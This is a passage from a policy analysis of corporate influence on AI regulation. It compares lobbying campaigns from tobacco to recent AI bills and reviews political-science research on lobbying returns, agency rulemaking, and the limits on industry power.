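The real gain would probably be smaller. GAO found that rules also take longer when managers prioritize other work, and faster drafting does not speed up a rule that an agency has set aside. Companies could also offset part of the gain by using AI to file more objections.

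In the Proposition 22 case, the lawyers had finished their written arguments by 1 February 2024, according to GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*. The court heard the case on 21 May and ruled on 25 July. Faster brief-writing would not have shortened those six months. California's constitution helped to limit the time between the hearing and the ruling, because it withholds a judge's salary if a case is still undecided more than 90 days after the parties submit it.

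AI is more likely to lengthen rulemaking than appeals. Appeals courts usually limit the length of briefs, but an agency must answer every significant comment, however many it receives. AI could also lengthen trials by making document requests easier to write, because a judge can limit them only after spending time on the dispute.

### Proposals for a faster response

Standing emergency powers offer the largest gain in speed, because Congress decides before the emergency who may act and on what grounds. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models is an example. The good-cause exception can't replace such a law, because it only lets an agency use its existing powers more quickly. Short-lived orders and rapid court review reduce the risk of abuse. Agencies can also take public comments after they act, as they did for 99 per cent of the emergency-style "interim final" rules that GAO reviewed.

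Delegated standards are slower but suit technical details. Legislators set the aim, and an agency or expert group writes and updates the tests. Experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in about ten months, while the AI Act itself took more than three years. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reviews, but at the current pace the horizon would grow about tenfold between reviews, so the agency would also need a way to revise a test early. Delegation also moves decisions into what Culpepper called quiet politics.

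A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This removes outdated rules, but it also affects who benefits when legislators do nothing. If a safety law expires after three years, its opponents only have to block renewal, which is much easier than repealing it. The June 2026 federal draft would have banned state laws for three years, after which the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted. Legislators who fear capture could put expiry dates on exemptions and preemption clauses and leave them off safety duties, which an agency could update instead.

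Waiting periods give the law more time by slowing the technology. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and uses it to help build the next. The 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's proposed range would stretch the cycle to nine months, so about five new models would come out during a four-year rulemaking instead of eight. Ninety days is long enough for outside experts to test a model or for a judge to hear an urgent case, but far too short for writing a new law. A waiting period would therefore do little good unless someone already had the power to stop the next step if the tests went badly.

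## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Companies have won delays more often than they have written a rule themselves. The table compares ten attempts as they stood in early December 2026. The entries on public attention and industry unity are judgements, and a dash means no public total exists for that campaign.

| Attempt | Aim | Main instrument | Known spending | Public attention | Industry unity | Outcome | How long it lasted |
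|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers, 1954–1998 | Delay, weaken, override | Funded research, costly lawsuits, state preemption | – | High on smoking, low on the companies' methods | Almost complete until 1997 | Paid smokers nothing; blocked many local rules | About four decades |
| Proposition 22, 2020 | Write | Ballot initiative | $200–224 million | Very high | High | Voters approved it | Core still in force after six years |
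| OpenAI's child-safety measure, 2026 | Write | Ballot initiative | $10 million pledged | High | No other developer took part | Sponsors shelved it; legislators passed a stricter law | Never took effect |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Stop or weaken | Letters and lobbying | – | High | Divided | Legislators amended it; the governor vetoed it | One year, until SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Weaken | Lobbying, poorly documented | – | Low | Two leading developers welcomed the result | Governor replaced much of the text | One year so far |
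| Federal preemption, 2025–26 | Override | Congress, executive order | – | High by July 2025 | Mostly united, except Anthropic | Congress passed nothing | – |
| AI super PACs, 2026 | Elect allies, deter opponents | Election spending | $79 million on congressional races, both camps together | High in a few races | Divided | Mixed | Winners take office in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Write | Private draft for congressional offices | – | Low until the leak | One company | Anthropic promised to revise it | Four days after publication |
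| EU duties for high-risk AI | Delay, weaken | Lobbying | – | Low | High | Legislators postponed them | 16 months for uses such as hiring |
| Social media laws | Suspend | Constitutional lawsuits | – | Moderate | High, through NetChoice | Judges blocked many laws; appeals courts revived several | 31 months in Ohio |

Of the three attempts to write a rule, only Proposition 22 became law, and it cost more than any other campaign with a known total. The two longest-lasting successes, tobacco's and Uber's, came from industries whose companies stayed united. But ten well-known cases can't show what usually happens, so the pattern needs testing against studies that chose their cases more systematically.

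### Who wins in a random sample of issues

The best such study is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They asked Washington lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which gave a random sample of 98 issues, weighted towards those that attracted more lobbying. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

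After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 per cent of issues. Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

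One reason is that the two sides were usually well matched. In a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's trade association faced ACT UP, a protest group with no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies and the drug companies had few, so the gap between the coalitions was much smaller than the gap between the two organizations. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Among those, the richer side won six of the seven cases where it defended existing policy and got some of the change it wanted in five of the other twelve.

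The administration's position mattered more than money. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing to change it, and a 29 per cent chance if it was. When the administration defended existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24 to 6 per cent.

Congress failed to pass a frontier safety law while President Trump opposed regulation, which fits this finding. The failure of preemption fits less well, because the president and most of the industry wanted preemption. But the state officials who opposed it were defending powers they already had, and defenders have the stronger position in these data.

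### Whose preferences policy follows

A better-known study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) seems to give the opposite answer. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then estimated how far the outcome depended on the views of people with median incomes, the views of affluent people (at the 90th income percentile) and the positions of interest groups. Affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence. The estimate for people with median incomes was close to zero, and newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

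Bashir (2015) doubts that the method could support this conclusion. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same policies, so the data contain little information about which group politicians follow. Bashir generated artificial data in which average citizens had just over half as much influence as the affluent, then applied a similar method. In more than a fifth of trials, it estimated that average citizens had essentially no influence. In the real data, the two groups were on opposite sides of 185 questions, and average citizens got their way on 47 per cent of them.

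Gilens and Page published a response, and the argument has continued. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that much of this research went wrong by looking only at questions on which income groups differ. That choice can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. The same caution may apply to Bashir's 47 per cent, which also comes only from disagreements.

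Most of this dispute concerns voters, and Bashir accepts that business has advantages. But he points out that business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups mainly because there were more of them, while individual groups of the two kinds had about equal influence. The whole model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes.

### Agency rules and the return on lobbying

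Business does better when agencies write the details. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that only comments from business influenced the final text, and that this influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules under White House review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

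Often the other side hardly takes part. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 environmental rules on toxic substances, in which regulated companies filed the vast majority of detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings. Some of their influence may be harmless, since companies have information about their factories that an agency needs. Still, Baumgartner and colleagues' balance between rival sides breaks down under these conditions.

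Lobbying can be profitable even when it barely changes a policy's chance of becoming law. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Lobbying changed the average policy's chance by just 0.05 percentage points. Kang estimates that a group with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so a 1.2-point change would be worth more than $6 million. Kang puts the average return on lobbying at 137 to 152 per cent.

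Much higher figures come from a 2004 tax holiday for companies that brought foreign profits home. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) calculated a return of more than $220 per dollar of lobbying. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) found about $32 in saved taxes per extra dollar, using a method designed to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. Both figures come from a campaign that succeeded. If a company spent a dollar on each of 100 such campaigns and only one returned $220, it would get back $2.20 per dollar.

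Returns also depend on whom a lobbyist can reach. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, by de Figueiredo and Silverman, found that universities earned $11 to $17 per dollar spent on lobbying if their senator sat on the committee that allocates federal money. Universities with no senator or representative on their chamber's committee earned roughly nothing.

Lobbying can have a larger effect on a single important bill. Ashwin Rode and a colleague estimate that lobbying cut the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing in 2009–10 by up to 12 percentage points, in research published by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

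### How the findings fit together

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Baumgartner and colleagues measured who wins when both sides take part, while Yackee and Yackee studied a setting where one side is often absent. Kang measured whether a small change in a bill's odds justifies the cost of lobbying. A company can therefore lose most of its campaigns, have little effect on the average bill and still profit from lobbying.

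Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few groups that have already won have good reason to keep spending to protect their position. This spending produces no visible change in policy. Cigarette makers were in this position for decades, and frontier developers started in it too, because almost no law restricted them.

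Together, the studies suggest that AI companies should do best when they defend existing policy or seek technical changes that nobody opposes. New York's negotiations over the RAISE Act and the EU's narrower definition of "safety component" fit this pattern well. Proposition 22 doesn't fit because it was a highly public campaign for a new law, but the companies outspent their opponents about ten to one, an imbalance that was rare in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample.

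### Public attention

Nobody has measured how more capable AI changes the limits on corporate influence, so its effects can only be inferred from how each limit works.

Public attention worked against OpenAI's child-safety measure and the state-law moratorium. It did not stop Proposition 22, because Uber could tell riders how the vote would affect them. It took decades to work against the tobacco companies, because they kept the science looking unsettled.

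Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much attention an issue received and whether policy changed. This is compatible with Culpepper's theory, which is about whether business gets its way, not whether policy changes.

AI will probably help specialists scrutinise policy more than it helps the general public. A reporter with a good model can find a strange exemption in a 269-page bill in minutes, but voters have no more time than before to read about it. They respond more readily to things they can see, such as data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. If people increasingly learn about AI policy from chatbots, developers will also have some control over what they hear.

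### Rival firms

Competition between companies checked their influence when Liggett broke with the other cigarette makers and when Anthropic opposed OpenAI over liability in Illinois. In California's 2026 dispute over car accidents, Uber had to bargain because trial lawyers could pay for a ballot measure of their own. Competition did not check companies' influence when they wanted the same thing, as Uber and Lyft did in 2020 and most of European industry did over the AI Act's start date.

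One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. A trade association can create the impression of consensus even if its members disagree, so public splits between developers are useful to legislators even when neither company is motivated by the public interest. But rivalry may do little to offset the influence of lobbying. In Kang's energy data, opposing lobbies cancelled only 20 per cent of lobbying's direct effect.

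More capable AI does not by itself change what companies want. It could weaken this limit indirectly if one developer pulled so far ahead that no rival could afford to oppose it, or strengthen the limit a little by making opposition cheaper for small companies. The first effect would matter more, but it depends on how concentrated the industry becomes.

### Leaks and disclosure

Routine disclosure has had less effect than leaks and the release of internal papers. Tobacco companies' internal papers destroyed their defence in court, though the decisive ones had stayed secret for more than thirty years, and a leak led to improvements in Anthropic's draft bill. California published the letters on SB 1047, which let readers trace many of the amendments, but American lobbying reports don't include the text a company proposes.

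AI would make disclosed documents much more useful. One person reading the industry's 35 million pages at two minutes a page would need nearly 600 working years. A model could search them in far less time, so a company could no longer hide much by giving its opponent more documents than people can read.

Leaks may become rarer, however, because they depend on people. A paralegal copied the Brown & Williamson papers, and three people told Politico about Anthropic's draft. If a company gives this work to AI agents, fewer employees will see anything worth leaking. A court could still order the company to hand over the agents' records, if the company had kept them and somebody knew to ask for them.

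### Independent courts

Courts have ruled both for and against companies. A federal judge found that the cigarette makers had deceived the public, Massachusetts's highest court kept a ride-hailing measure off the ballot, and xAI failed to block California's training-data law. But in 2000 the Supreme Court stopped the FDA from regulating cigarettes, and NetChoice won injunctions that kept several laws from taking effect for years.

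Courts have demanded a detailed record in such lawsuits since *Moody*, and AI may weaken that obstacle by making the record cheaper to compile. State lawyers could use the same tools to check a company's record, but a more complete record would still remove an easy reason for judges to refuse an injunction.

Judges' independence does not depend on how well either side writes, so more capable AI would not affect it unless judges came to rely on a model developed by a litigant.

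### Several levels of government

Companies that won in one place have often lost in another. Uber had to give British drivers the minimum wage, and Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. But a higher government can undo a company's local loss by overriding the lower one, as state legislatures did for tobacco companies and as Texas did for Uber after its defeat in Austin.

AI would probably help a large company fight bills in many states at once, which otherwise takes a lot of staff. If better tools raised a company's chance of stopping each of 20 state bills from 90 to 95 per cent, its chance of stopping all 20 would rise from 12 to 36 per cent. Small legislatures would also gain, since they could adapt another state's law without a large staff. Governors and attorneys general would be just as keen to keep their own powers.

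### Elections

An election can undo an industry's lobbying by replacing the officials it had persuaded, but it can also help an industry. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how the Clinton administration limited the land that mines could use for processing ore. The mining industry got only a small exemption from Congress, but the Bush administration dropped the policy after the 2000 election. By contrast, the Democratic victories of November 2026 made broad preemption less likely.

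Elections work poorly on issues that few people base their vote on, as AI policy still was in 2026. They also can't easily change rules that companies have made hard to amend, such as Proposition 22, which the California legislature can amend only with a seven-eighths vote.

Persuasive chatbots could weaken this limit in very close races, but speed may be the larger problem. At METR's estimated pace, models' time horizons double six to seven times from one congressional election to the next, so the technology changes a great deal before voters can replace legislators who made a poor decision.

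### What famous cases hide

How a case turns out affects whether it becomes famous. We know about tobacco because lawyers forced the companies to open their files, and about Anthropic's draft because somebody leaked it. If a company quietly inserts a definition into a bill, there is no scandal to draw attention to it.

Publicly known cases can understate how often companies succeed in changing the law if quiet attempts succeed more often than loud ones but are reported less. Suppose companies make 80 quiet attempts and 20 loud ones, and succeed in half of the quiet attempts and a quarter of the loud ones. Their true success rate is 45 per cent. If the public hears of every loud attempt but only one quiet attempt in 20, it will know of 24 attempts and seven successes, a rate of 29 per cent. Known cases can also overstate the success rate, because reporters prefer a dramatic victory to a bill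 that dies in committee. A study of only the 45 energy policies that passed would have missed the 493 that did not.

Random sampling removes part of this problem, but it can't include issues that nobody raised, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably undercounts lawsuits and small regulatory matters. Kang notes in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* that lobbying may keep some policies off the agenda, and that its effect on the content of bills needs more research. Many of the changes AI companies have won, such as the amendments to SB 1047, are changes to the content of bills.

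Weak enforcement is even harder to see, since it involves no vote, veto or judgment. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that officials had let technology companies break some rules for up to ten years because the officials did not understand what was happening and lacked the staff to act. The interviewee gave the example of racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook.

The AI cases are also very recent, so early impressions of them may not last. In 1970, the tobacco industry had seen sixteen years of almost unbroken success, and in October 2024, the failure of SB 1047 looked like a complete defeat for regulation.
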